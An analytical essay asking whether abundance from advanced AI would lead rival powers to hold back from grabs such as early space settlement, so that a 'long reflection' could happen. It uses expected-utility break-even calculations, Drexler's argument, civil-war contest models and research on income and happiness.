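# Would Abundance from AI Make Rival Powers Hold Back? The Argument and Its Limits

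## What restraint among several powers means, and the argument from abundance

According to the argument from abundance, once advanced artificial intelligence had made rival states or companies very rich, each would have so much to lose and so little left to gain that none would risk a fight to get more. If that is right, these powers might leave enormous, irreversible decisions open for a long time, even with no government above them to make them wait. Such decisions include sending self-copying machines to settle other stars and fixing one set of values for every later generation.

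The argument matters mostly because moral philosophers have proposed a "long reflection" that rivals might never be able to carry out.

### The long reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord described the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, a condition Ord calls existential security. It would then take its time deciding what sort of future it wants before acting on the answer. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, describes the period as lasting perhaps tens of thousands of years and coming before any attempt to spread to the stars (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

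The reason to wait is the risk of a moral mistake too large to repair. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending Ord's idea, argues that if people had settled the galaxy a few centuries ago, they might have taken slavery with them. A mistaken moral theory could do as much damage. Totalism, a leading view in population ethics, ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, so it can favour a universe crowded with barely happy minds. Critical-level views subtract something for every life below a certain threshold, so the same crowd could make things worse than if it had never existed. Filling the galaxy according to the wrong theory would lose most of its potential value.

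How long all this would take is disputed. *For A Deep Reflection* says that Ord never meant the proposal as an exact plan. It treats a thousand-year halt to progress as untenable and suggests that AI systems could do more reflecting in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand. Stefan Torges, in a November 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". The difference matters for rival powers because the same leaders could remain in office throughout a five-year wait, while no state has yet lasted ten thousand years.

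In space, the powers would have to refrain from seeding distant star systems with microbes, founding independent colonies that can expand further by themselves, and launching von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find. This list comes from *The Case Against The Stars* (Caleb, 2026), which aims to prevent suffering, but anyone who wanted to keep options open would list much the same acts. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also proposes delaying large-scale extraction of resources inside the solar system. Outside space policy, the powers would have to refrain from imposing a single set of values on everyone by means that later generations could not undo.

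The economist Robin Hanson thinks any such list misses most of the problem. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small local choices move together and, within decades, add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic would. This seems right about irreversible change in general, and it limits what voluntary restraint can achieve. Nobody decides how a culture drifts in the way a government decides whether to launch a probe, so nobody can choose to hold that drift back. The proposal is therefore plausible, if at all, only for a short list of deliberate acts that others can see.

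### Why a singleton might seem necessary

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. In a multipolar order, by contrast, there are several powers with no authority above them. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that did little except keep the peace in the background. Bostrom even allows for a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, provided the code is strict enough to steer the conduct of the whole world. By that standard, rivals who jointly policed a very demanding treaty might already have formed a singleton. Voluntary multipolar restraint is a looser arrangement in which several independent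 powers each refrain from irreversible moves without a higher authority forcing them to.

The argument that restraint requires a singleton rests on the incentive to go first. Even if every power would like everyone to wait, each may launch early if it expects the others to, since unclaimed resources go to whoever arrives first and the second to arrive may find little left. Bostrom cites a 1998 model by Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton, colonists would race outward and burn up resources they might have held in common. A singleton could forbid the race. Something similar could happen within the solar system. Forethought warns that whoever first seized its unowned resources, including perhaps a billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth, might turn a temporary technical lead into permanent material superiority without attacking anyone.

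This worry also has a near-term version. In an episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord* (2026), two speakers discuss whether the United States could lock its rivals out of space if SpaceX gives it around 99% of the world's launch capacity, which could happen once the Starship rocket is flying. One of them, Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build that capability but hold back from using it. He is predicting restraint without a singleton, but the prediction comes from a discussion of nuclear deterrence and does not depend on anyone being satisfied with a share.

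Bostrom himself listed several dangers of a singleton, and they apply to one meant to guard the long reflection. If a state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and better-run societies nearby can serve as a model for reform. Under a bad singleton, none of this is possible, because it has no neighbours. Trying to create a singleton by force, against rivals with real strength, could itself start the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent. A singleton with good enough surveillance might also last forever, so an authority set up to prevent irreversible choices could itself turn out to be one. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but these dangers are a reason to want another route to the long reflection, and the argument from abundance offers one.

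### The argument, step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. The total will be vast. Advanced AI will multiply the resources open to humanity by a very large factor, a thousand or far more.
2. Each power can count on a large share of that total. Its *assured share* is what it will have if it does not try to seize more.
3. Value rises ever more slowly with resources. The step from today's holdings to the assured share brings most of what a power wants, and the further step to owning everything adds comparatively little.
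4. A grab, meaning an attempt to take more than the assured share, puts that share at risk. Other powers will resist, and the one that tries may lose the fight or wreck the prize.
5. So each power holds back by choice.

Premises 3 and 4 support restraint only together. If extra resources were worth little but could be taken without risk or loss, a power would take them because they would still be worth something. If taking them were dangerous but each addition were worth as much as the last, a bold power might gamble for everything. Premise 2 is easy to overlook, but a power that expects no share of the resources may have every reason to fight, however large the total.

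There is also a gap between the conclusion and the long reflection. The premises give powers reason not to seize what others count on, but settling an empty star system takes nothing that anyone now holds. A power could therefore respect its neighbours' holdings and still launch its probes on the first possible day. To close the gap, either the other powers must regard an early launch as a grab and be willing to oppose it, or all the powers must have agreed beforehand how to divide space among them. The same problem arises with values. A power that permanently fixed its own values, for its own territory only, would not be taking anything from anyone in the sense premise 4 requires. As it stands, the argument applies to attempts to fix values for the whole world.

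### Where the argument comes from

The earliest related argument is a thought experiment by David Hume. In *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines that nature gives every person everything the greediest appetite could want, without labour or uncertainty. In such a world, he says, nobody would have thought of justice, by which he means chiefly the rules of property. If someone took an object of mine, I could just reach out for another as good. As real evidence, he cites water and air, which people leave in common although nothing is more necessary to them.

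Hume had already made the point in the *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the passage that *Justice and Property* reprints, he says that either perfect abundance or unlimited generosity would make justice useless.

Hume concluded that where everything is unlimited, no one needs to hold back, because taking harms no one. The modern argument from abundance concerns a supply that is huge but finite, which the powers still have to divide, and it bases restraint on the danger of a fight. Hume's example of the sea shows the difference. He noted that defenders of the freedom of the seas insist that ships can sail the ocean without using it up, but some states had claimed exclusive dominion over the water anyway because the profits of navigation do run out.

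Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced diminishing returns to the literature on AI. Its fourteenth chapter covers collaboration among projects trying to build very capable AI, and the danger that they will neglect safety in a race to finish first. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 28*, the chapter argues that rivals may find a fair division easier to accept than one would think, because each further unit of resources matters less to human beings than the one before. Bostrom also warns that returns may diminish less in future, for instance if resources can buy extra years of life, whereas today they mostly buy entertainment that people have no time for. Later writers have tended to omit this warning. The discussion concerns cooperation between AI projects before the technology arrives, and does not directly address restraint afterwards.

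Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, used the same idea to argue for generosity. After enough growth, a small fraction of output could largely satisfy many values, so it becomes important that each of those values gets at least a little. Their advice is about what those in control ought to give away, which is a separate question from whether rivals would leave one another alone.

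The fullest statement of the argument is *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a London talk by Eric Drexler (2018), an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. The title adapts the economists' term for a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose two parties each hold half of everything, and the total grows by 50%. If one party ends up with 90% of the new total, the other has 0.15 of the original stock, down from 0.5. If the total instead grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other holds 100 times the original stock, which is 200 times what it started with. Drexler measures value by a logarithm, so with growth on that scale he finds little difference in value between a reasonable share and everything. Trying to take everything, however, invites a conflict that would not otherwise occur. "Greed brings risk", he said, and once a party allows for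 that risk, the attempt has negative value. His example was the South China Sea, where a dispute over resources would look absurd to governments that all foresaw great plenty.

The argument requires all the powers to foresee the abundance. Drexler wanted draft agreements and scenario planning in place early, so that when AI began visibly to transform the economy, every government would know that the others also knew what they could gain. *Paretotopian goal alignment* (Drexler, 2024) restates the case as an essay and is more open about its limits. It grants that the desire for status can get in the way and that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". It also asserts that a power can be secure against a much richer neighbour. The argument depends heavily on that claim, but the essay leaves its defence for later.

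Drexler thus uses all four premises and applies them to nations. He is the only writer in this line of argument who directly addresses restraint between powers. However, his aim is an agreed division and an end to arms races. He does not discuss a long reflection or whether anyone would delay settling space, so applying his reasoning to those questions takes it further than he did.

The popular version comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In an April 2025 interview with *Time*, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said the world he has in mind is no longer zero-sum, "at least from a resource perspective", meaning that one side's gain need not be another's loss. In his account, AI helps to achieve fusion power, better batteries or superconductors, and energy becomes almost free. Cheap energy makes it cheap to desalinate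 water, ending water shortages, and to make rocket fuel from seawater, bringing the asteroids' resources within reach. Since scarcity is a major source of conflict, abundance should remove a good part of that conflict. Asked about those who would grow rich from the asteroids, Hassabis conceded that people would probably still want power and that politics would have to deal with it.

Hassabis has often repeated the phrase "radical abundance" since then. He used it in an interview with *Wired* later that spring, which Burleigh (2025) reported in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, and again in February 2026, when Fortune (2026) noted that he now expected a turbulent decade first. He offers premise 1 and a general hope that conflicts over resources will fade, but he does not explain why a power with the means to take more would decline to. Perrigo (2025) raises this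 problem in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*, objecting that abundance would not remove the incentives of states and companies to amass resources and compete.

### How large the total might be

The word "vast" covers several quantities that differ by many orders of magnitude, and they would become available at very different times.

The most modest figure concerns the ordinary economy. Bostrom and colleagues asked how large world output would have to be for 5% of it to pay every human being 40,000 dollars a year. For 7.6 billion people, the payments come to about 300 trillion dollars, so total output must reach roughly 6 quadrillion. World output in 2017 was 81 trillion dollars at market exchange rates, or 128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries, so it would have to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. Over the past century, output per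 person has doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. Hanson has argued that after human-level machine intelligence arrives, the economy could double every year or even every month, which would shorten the time needed to between six months and six years.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has influenced how AI developers picture the future, starts from energy instead in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Humanity now uses on the order of 10^13 watts. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, and if solar panels captured 5 or 10% of it, each person's share would be about a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a whole body on 100, so with machines as efficient as biology, a million watts could run the equivalent of 50,000 human brains, or 10,000 human-sized robots,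 for every person alive. At 100 dollars an hour, which Shulman takes as today's price for skilled work, one of those brains working around the clock would earn close to a million dollars a year. He puts the 50,000 together at more than 50 billion, though straight multiplication gives about 44 billion. That is what the labour would cost to hire now, but no one could expect to earn that much from it, because such a large supply would push the price of the work down towards the cost of the electricity.

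Waste heat would then limit growth on Earth. The planet can radiate only so much heat into space, and an economy that produced more would make it uninhabitable. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does. Drexler uses a round figure of 10^26 watts for the same resource, some ten trillion times what humans now consume.

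Spacecraft from Earth could in principle reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars beyond the solar system. Bostrom and colleagues take this range from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. It assumes that self-copying probes travel at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light and that no other civilisation is in the way. Ten powers that split the lower figure equally would have 10^17 stars each.

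These quantities differ even more in timing than in size. If AI speeds up growth as Hanson and Shulman expect, abundance on Earth could arrive within years or decades. Hassabis allows decades just to build the infrastructure for mining asteroids, although he also told *Wired* that humanity would begin to colonise the galaxy around 2030. Most of the value of the distant stars would come only over immensely long periods.

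This difference in timing helps the case for restraint in one way. Income, medicine and leisure for people now alive depend on the Earth's resources and perhaps those of the near solar system, so a power that left the stars alone for a century would give up almost nothing its present citizens could enjoy. For the same reason, the large number of stars available is a poor guide to how contented anyone will be in the meantime. That number matters only to actors who care about the very distant future. These actors also have the most to gain from reaching the stars first, and Bostrom and colleagues expect them to become more common if technology lets people live extremely long lives.

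Premise 1 is open to dispute because two powers with different estimates of the total can both think they are getting less than their share. Premise 2 requires a division that the powers accept and that a fast-growing rival cannot later overturn. Premise 3 has to hold for whatever the powers want, which may include rank, dominance, or as much as possible of something they value without limit. Premise 4 depends on the odds that a grab would succeed, and on whether a power that would be content with its share can tell that its rivals would be too.

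## When a certain share is worth more than a gamble for everything

Premise 3 of the argument from abundance is about how little a power would gain by taking everything, and premise 4 is about what it might lose by trying. Comparing the two requires a common scale. Economists use *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is to the actor choosing. They rank gambles by *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble with a 30% chance of utility 10 and a 70% chance of utility 0 has an expected utility of 3. An actor who follows the theory would give up that gamble for any certain outcome with a utility above 3.

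Utility need not rise in proportion to resources. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. Both options give power over one life on average, so someone who prefers the certain one must value power over the first life more than the average value of power over each of the other nine. Diminishing returns of this kind make an actor averse to risk, so it will turn down some gambles that would leave it richer on average. The example is about ordinary individuals, and governments may not share the preference.

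### The condition for restraint

Suppose a power has to choose between its assured share and a grab. Let p be the chance that the grab succeeds, and u the power's utility. It does at least as well by holding back when

u(share) ≥ p · u(everything) + (1 − p) · u(what a loser keeps)

The left side is the utility of the share, which carries no risk. The right side is the expected utility of trying to take everything. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, the chance of winning at which a grab is exactly as good as keeping the assured share:

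p* = [u(share) − u(what a loser keeps)] ÷ [u(everything) − u(what a loser keeps)]

A power does better to grab for everything only if it rates its chance of winning above p*. The denominator is the difference in utility between losing and winning everything, and the numerator is the part of that difference that the assured share already covers. If the share covers 90% of the difference, a grab makes sense only when the chance of victory is above 90%. Only differences in utility count, so the starting point and units of the utility scale do not affect p*.

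What a loser keeps matters a good deal, and it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. Informal versions of the argument usually leave it out and compare only the share with everything.

### Drexler's two expansions

Drexler presented the model in the 2018 talk as a graph, with each party's holdings on its own axis. When the total is fixed, every division lies on a straight line, and one party's gain is the other's loss. Growth moves the line outwards. Drexler compared a 1.5-fold expansion with a 1,000-fold one and asked what happens in each if one party is greedy.

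The graph shows what happens when one party takes 90% of the new total, and when it takes all the growth but leaves its rival with the 0.5 it started with. After a 1.5-fold expansion, taking 90% is harsher because it pushes the rival below its starting point. The rival does better under the 90% split after a 1,000-fold expansion, since a tenth of the total is then far more than 0.5.

Drexler also compares taking 90% with taking a fair half, from the point of view of the party that might be greedy. As an illustration, he uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. If a party holds half of today's resources and the total grows by a factor of K, keeping a half share adds ln K to its utility, which is 0.41 for 1.5-fold growth and 6.9 for 1,000-fold growth. Taking 90% instead of half adds a further ln 1.8, or about 0.59, however much the total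 grows. This extra gain is larger than the fair gain with 1.5-fold growth but only about a twelfth of it with 1,000-fold growth, which is the sense in which Drexler finds the difference small.

Drexler's further claim, that the risk of conflict makes greed a losing bet, is harder to check. The talk gives no probability of winning and does not specify what a loser keeps, so it is unclear how large the risk has to be for the claim to hold.

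### How sure of victory a power would have to be

Suppose two equal powers hold 0.5 each, and the total is about to grow K-fold. If neither tries to take everything, each will have K/2. If one tries and succeeds, it gets all of K. If it fails, it keeps only the 0.5 it has today, and its rival gets the growth.

With logarithmic utility, the break-even probability of winning is ln K ÷ ln 2K. At K = 1.5 it is about 37%, so a power with an even chance of winning would attack. It rises to 91% at K = 1,000 and 97% at K = 10⁹.

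The formula is easier to understand in doublings. If the total doubles n times, the assured share is n doublings above today's holdings, and owning everything is one more doubling. The share therefore provides n of the n + 1 doublings. A thousandfold expansion is about ten doublings, which gives ten elevenths. The six doublings that Bostrom and colleagues needed for their worldwide basic income give six sevenths, or 86%.

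Each doubling of resources raises the break-even probability by less than the one before. The first ten doublings raise it from zero to 91%, but reaching 99% takes 99 doublings, a growth factor of about 6 × 10²⁹. Even the full output of the Sun, about ten trillion times the energy humanity now uses, would raise it only to 98%. So a power that thought itself almost certain to win would still try to take everything. It could be that confident even if both sides held equal resources, since it might be well ahead in weapons or AI.

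Other utility functions give very different break-even probabilities, as the table shows. With linear utility, twice the resources are always twice as good. With u = 1 − 0.5/x, where x is the amount of resources the power holds, today's 0.5 has utility 0, and utility stays below 1 however large x gets.

| Growth of the total | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility | u = 1 − 0.5/x |
|---|---|---|---|
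| 1.5-fold | 25% | 37% | 50% |
| 2-fold | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 1,000-fold | just under 50% | 91% | 99.95% |
| 1,000,000,000-fold | just under 50% | 97% | all but one chance in two billion |

With linear utility, the chance of success needed to justify a grab never passes 50%, however large the total. With u = 1 − 0.5/x, the required chance is always twice as high, so at 1,000-fold growth a failure risk of about 1 in 2,000 is enough to deter a grab. Once growth is large, the shape of the utility function therefore matters far more than the size of the total, including how many stars are within reach. Which shape fits real people and governments is an empirical question.

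The set-up oddly assumes that a successful aggressor takes everything from its rival, while a failed aggressor keeps what it has today. If a winner also had to leave 0.5 to the other side, the logarithmic figure for 1.5-fold growth would rise from 37% to 58%. The figure for 1,000-fold growth would barely change.

The example also ignores the destruction a fight would cause. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the total, the chance of victory that a power with logarithmic utility needs to justify fighting at 1,000-fold growth rises from 91% to 94%. If it would destroy half, the winner would end up with K/2, which it could have had without fighting, so no chance of victory would justify the attempt. This holds for any power that prefers more to less, including one with linear utility.

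What the loser keeps matters even more. If a failed aggressor keeps only 0.05, a tenth of what it has now, the break-even probability is 80% even for 1.5-fold growth. If failure means losing everything, logarithmic utility falls without limit, so only certain victory would justify attacking, even if the total never grows. Nuclear deterrence follows roughly this logic, which does not depend on abundance.

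### Plenty expected and plenty enjoyed

Drexler's figure for the value of greed, ln 1.8, does not depend on K. Under logarithmic utility, going from half the total to 90% is worth 0.59, and going from half to everything is worth 0.69, whether the total is one farm or a galaxy. Growth therefore leaves the prize as attractive as before, but it increases what a power loses if the grab fails, because a loser who keeps today's 0.5 misses out on growth worth ln K.

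The main weakness of the logarithmic model is that each power holds back because it fears missing the boom. This is easy to overlook because the popular version of the argument suggests that a power will become too rich to bother fighting, which never happens in the model.

Now suppose the boom is over and each power has K/2 in hand. A failed aggressor would keep a tenth of its holdings, or K/20. The break-even probability is then ln 10 ÷ ln 20, or about 77%, whatever the size of K, so rich powers would need the same odds as poor ones. Before a thousandfold expansion the figure was 91%, so under these assumptions expecting abundance restrains the powers more than already having it.

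The chance of winning at which attacking breaks even depends on how much a loser would keep. It is 50% if a failed aggressor would keep half its holdings, 87% if it would keep a hundredth, and 91% if it would keep a thousandth. The last figure is the same as before the boom because falling from 500 to 0.5 also leaves a thousandth. In principle, a victor could take as large a share of a loser's holdings after the boom as before it.

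In practice, taking everything is probably harder after the boom. Before it, a victor can shut its rival out of future factories and power stations, perhaps just by controlling the leading AI systems or the routes into space. Afterwards, the victor has to take them from an owner who has had time to defend them. A loser would then keep more, which lowers the break-even probability. But the same defences make a grab less likely to succeed, and it is hard to say in general which effect is larger.

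The problem remains with other standard utility functions. With the same nine-tenths loss, the break-even probability after the boom is 47% for linear utility and 95% for u = 1 − 0.5/x, again for every K. With all three functions, multiplying every outcome by the same number leaves the break-even probability unchanged. Faster diminishing returns make a power more cautious at every level of wealth, but not increasingly cautious as it gets richer. That would require it to become less willing to gamble a given *fraction* of its wealth as that wealth grows.

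A power with a fixed limit on its wants has no material reason to attack once it reaches that limit, but if it would still have enough after a defeat, it has no material reason to avoid war either. Suppose it wants 10 units of resources and has no use for more. If it already has 500, it gains nothing from owning 1,000, so greed will never lead it to attack. But if it would keep 50 after a defeat, it would lose nothing it has a use for. A quarrel over rank or principle could then start a war that concern about resources would not prevent.

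### Drexler's reply

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the later essay, addresses the difficulty in a footnote. It describes someone who has $100,000 a year to spend and compares two prospects. In the first, the income either stays at $100,000 or rises to $200,000. In the second, it rises to either $100 million or $200 million. Logarithmic utility gives both doublings the same value. Drexler observes that most people would be far more eager to double their present income than to double a windfall that had already changed their lives. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the situation from which a person views it. His argument therefore requires that the powers face "in effect a single-step decision" about the whole expansion.

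The observation about incomes is surely right, but taken alone it shows only that logarithmic utility flattens out too slowly. With a function shaped like 1 − 0.5/x, the step from 100,000 to 200,000 dollars is worth a thousand times as much as the step from 100 million to 200 million, and we can explain this difference without considering anyone's point of view.

Drexler's own explanation is that the point of view matters. But someone who has lived on 100 million a year for a decade judges the choice from that position, and may well find the second 100 million interesting again. So the footnote strengthens the case that powers will hold back before the boom, but weakens the case that they will still do so afterwards.

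We can check the requirement of a single decision against the worked example. The essay puts ordinary world growth at around 3.5% a year. A power that looks one year ahead, and would lose only that year's growth if it failed, has a break-even probability of about 5%. The probability rises to 50% for a power that looks ahead to the next doubling, and to 91% for one that looks ahead to the next ten doublings. The growth may be the same in all three cases, with only the planning horizon differing. Drexler says in the talk that horizons long enough to span a change this large have no historical precedent.

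Fast growth would strengthen the case for holding back. If output doubled every month, as Hanson thinks possible, a thousandfold expansion would take ten months, and the leaders who held back would soon see the result. If output doubled every year, the same expansion would take ten years, which is longer than many governments last.

However, fast growth doesn't stop a power from choosing again in the eleventh month. One decision settles the matter only if something makes it hard to reopen. A binding agreement might do this, as might defences good enough to make every later grab hopeless. Drexler proposes such defences, and argues that "genuinely defensive systems" would let rivals escape arms races. If these systems exist, the chance of a successful grab stays low for good, and restraint can outlast the boom. But a power with linear utility would also hold back if it had only a 30% chance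 of winning, so restraint would then depend mostly on the defences and much less on how content each power is with its share.

This is a serious problem for the long reflection, which would have to continue long after abundance had arrived on Earth. The powers would then be like people who already live on 100 million a year. Distant space is a partial exception, since the powers would not yet have obtained most of its resources, but the prospect of obtaining them will restrain only powers that care about what happens there.

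### Wealth raises the prize and the cost of fighting together

The same cancellation appears in economic research on civil war. Poor countries have far more civil wars than rich ones, and a common explanation is that poor people give up little by fighting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic Shocks and Civil War*, modeled this explanation formally and found that it does not account for the pattern, because poverty also reduces what people can win by fighting.

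The standard tool in this field is the contest model, which Blattman and Miguel (2010), in *Civil War*, explain in a long survey of the literature. Each side divides its resources between production and weapons, and the winner consumes what both have produced. If the sides have G₁ and G₂ weapons, the first side wins with probability

p₁ = G₁ᵐ ÷ (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

where m measures how decisive weapons are. A side with twice its rival's weapons wins two times in three if m is 1, and four times in five if m is 2. Combined with the worked example, the formula shows how lopsided things would have to be before a grab made sense. To reach the 91% that goes with 1,000-fold growth and logarithmic utility, a power would need ten times its rival's weapons if m is 1, but only a little over three times as many if m is 2.

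In these models, a richer economy raises both the value of the production lost by fighting and the amount the winner takes. iiG's *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, a page describing Chassang and Padró i Miquel's project, calls such models "income-neutral" because the resources each side puts into taking from the other do not typically shrink as incomes rise.

Blattman and Miguel report that the political scientist James Fearon made a similar point, noting that the two effects can cancel exactly if a state gets all its revenue from taxing its citizens' incomes. Income then matters only if utility, or the way the state collects revenue, is nonlinear.

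Fearon (2008), in *Economic development, insurgency, and civil war*, had to add an assumption to explain why insurgency is more common in poor countries. Giavazzi (2010), in *Review of "Institutions and Economic Performance"*, reports that Fearon assumed people become more averse to risk as they grow richer, and finds the evidence for this "not compelling". The argument from abundance needs a similar assumption if the wealth a power already has is to make it more cautious.

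Another explanation, which Giavazzi suggests, is that as countries get richer, their governments' ability to defeat guerrillas improves faster than the guerrillas' ability to fight. Rich countries would then be peaceful because rebels have little chance of winning. This explanation does not easily support the argument from abundance, because while growth may strengthen a government against rebels, two great powers that both grow a thousandfold can both buy better weapons.

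Chassang and Padró i Miquel found that the cost of fighting does explain a different pattern, the outbreak of civil wars after a sudden fall in income. Blattman and Miguel give the condition for peace in their model. With slightly changed symbols it is

y · [1 − 2p(1 − c)] ≥ δ · (pW − V)

Here y is this year's output, c is the fraction of it that a war destroys, and p is an attacker's chance of winning. W is the value of the future to a victor, V is its value if peace continues, and δ discounts later years. The left side is what an attacker gives up now, and the right side is what it gains afterwards. Permanently doubling a country's wealth doubles y, W and V, so peace is exactly as secure as before. A slump that will soon pass lowers y but barely changes W and V, so an attacker gives up less by fighting for nearly the same gain.

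An expected boom acts much like a slump in this formula, because present output is tiny compared with what the victor will later own. Suppose an attacker wins 51% of the time and a war destroys 30% of the year's output. The victor gets the whole future economy, while under peace each side gets half. The left side then equals 0.286 of one side's yearly output. If the economy never grows and each later year counts for 10% less than the one before, the right side is 0.18, and peace holds. If all future output will be a thousand times larger, the right side is 180, and each side would rather attack.

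This is the opposite of Drexler's conclusion because the formula counts resources linearly. An attacker loses some of today's output by going to war, but if future resources are large enough, even a slight edge in the fight for them is worth more than that loss. Blattman and Miguel do list a lower risk of war among the effects of expected growth that the wider theory predicts. That would follow from the formula if growth depended on peace, since a war would then ruin much of what the victor had won, but not if AI and solar panels would produce just as much for a conqueror.

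The source of the wealth also matters. Blattman and Miguel describe a model by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó in which a boom in labour-intensive industry raises wages, so people have more to lose by leaving work to fight, and the risk of conflict falls. A boom in capital-intensive industry increases the risk because it makes control of the state more valuable without raising wages. An economy in which machines do nearly all the work would be extremely capital-intensive. If the model carries over to rival states, there is reason to doubt that abundance from AI would calm them as prosperity based on wages might.

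*Vote or fight* provides some evidence that the probability of fighting has fallen little as world income has risen, although countries closer to the most productive economies fight markedly less. So peace seems to be associated with relative wealth, which a shared boom cannot raise for every country.

A power that holds back will get its assured share only if its rival also holds back, but all these calculations, including Drexler's, treat that share as certain. In *Mutual fear and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008), each side weighs its fear of attack against the income it gives up by mobilising, which offers both protection and a chance to seize resources.

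The worked example can include the same fear. Let r be the chance that the rival strikes first and reduces the waiting power to today's 0.5. With logarithmic utility, the break-even probability is then the old figure multiplied by 1 − r. At 1,000-fold growth, it falls from 91% to 73% if r is 20%, and to 50% if r is 45%, so that even odds are enough to justify striking first. If the total is a million times larger again, r only has to reach 48% to have the same effect.

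## How quickly additional wealth stops mattering

The case for restraint depends heavily on how curved people's utility functions are. Economists usually describe this curvature with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma). When γ is constant, each doubling of a person's consumption divides the value of the next dollar by 2^γ. If γ is 0, the next dollar keeps its full value, which is linear utility. If γ is 1, its value halves, which is logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, its value falls to a quarter, as with the function 1 − 0.5/x. Utility has an upper limit only if γ is above 1.

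Researchers infer γ from choices about work, insurance and investment, and their estimates vary widely. Evidence on how much people choose to work mostly points to values below 2. The standard model of investment can explain why shares have paid so much more than safe bonds only if γ is above 10, which most economists take as a sign that the model is incomplete. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses values of 1, 2 and 3 and notes that macroeconomists concentrate on values of 1 and above. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a blog post, puts the measured value for people at around 1.5.

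Differences in γ within this range considerably change how likely a grab must be to succeed before it is worth attempting. In the example of two equal powers facing thousandfold growth, the break-even probability is 70% if γ is 0.5, 91% if it is 1, and 99% if it is 1.5. After the boom, when a failed aggressor would keep a tenth of its holdings, the break-even probability is 77% if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and 88% if it is 1.5.

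### Income and well-being

Surveys of happiness offer another way to estimate the curve. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt sad for much of it. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found that average happiness kept rising in step with the logarithm of income well past $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, and collected about 1.7 million ratings on a continuous scale.

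The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reports a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, each doubling of income below $100,000 went with a rise of about 1.3 points out of 100, and each doubling above it with a rise of about a quarter of a point. At the median, happiness kept rising at much the same rate above $100,000, and among the happiest 30% it seemed to rise faster. The yes-or-no questions had not shown this continued rise because most happy people already gave the best possible answers.

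All these differences are small. Median happiness at a household income of $250,000 was about five points higher than at $15,000, or a little over one point per doubling. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as a weekend and less than a third as much as a headache.

If wealth is all that is at stake, the weak effect of having more of it shrinks the prize and the loss equally, so the break-even probability of success stays the same. The weak effect favours restraint only when a grab also endangers something else, such as lives or a leader's freedom.

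Newer work on the same data has not settled where a plateau begins, if there is one. Bennedsen (2024) estimated the threshold from the data and found that happiness levelled off above $200,000, using a model that allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. *Connecting the dots* (Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe, 2026) removed the jump and found that happiness kept rising above $200,000. The best-fitting threshold moved to $500,000, above which the data contain only one income bracket.

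Killingsworth has also compared the phone sample with millionaires from several countries and members of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, life satisfaction averaged just over 4 out of 7 among people on low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest. The gap in life satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

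This pattern doesn't rule out diminishing returns, because a logarithmic curve could also produce it. Going from $15,000 to $75,000 a year takes 2.3 doublings, and going from $75,000 to $7.5 million takes another 6.6, which is also nearly three times as many. Samples of very wealthy people can also be very small. Diener, Horwitz and Emmons (1985), in *Happiness of the Very Wealthy*, wrote to 100 people on the Forbes list and heard back from 49. Their average well-being was only modestly higher than that of 62 people living in the same areas.

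The answer also depends on which feeling a survey asks about. *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress* (Akkiraju and Rao, 2025) found that, among 2.05 million American adults surveyed, stress became less common as household income rose to about $63,000 and more common above that.

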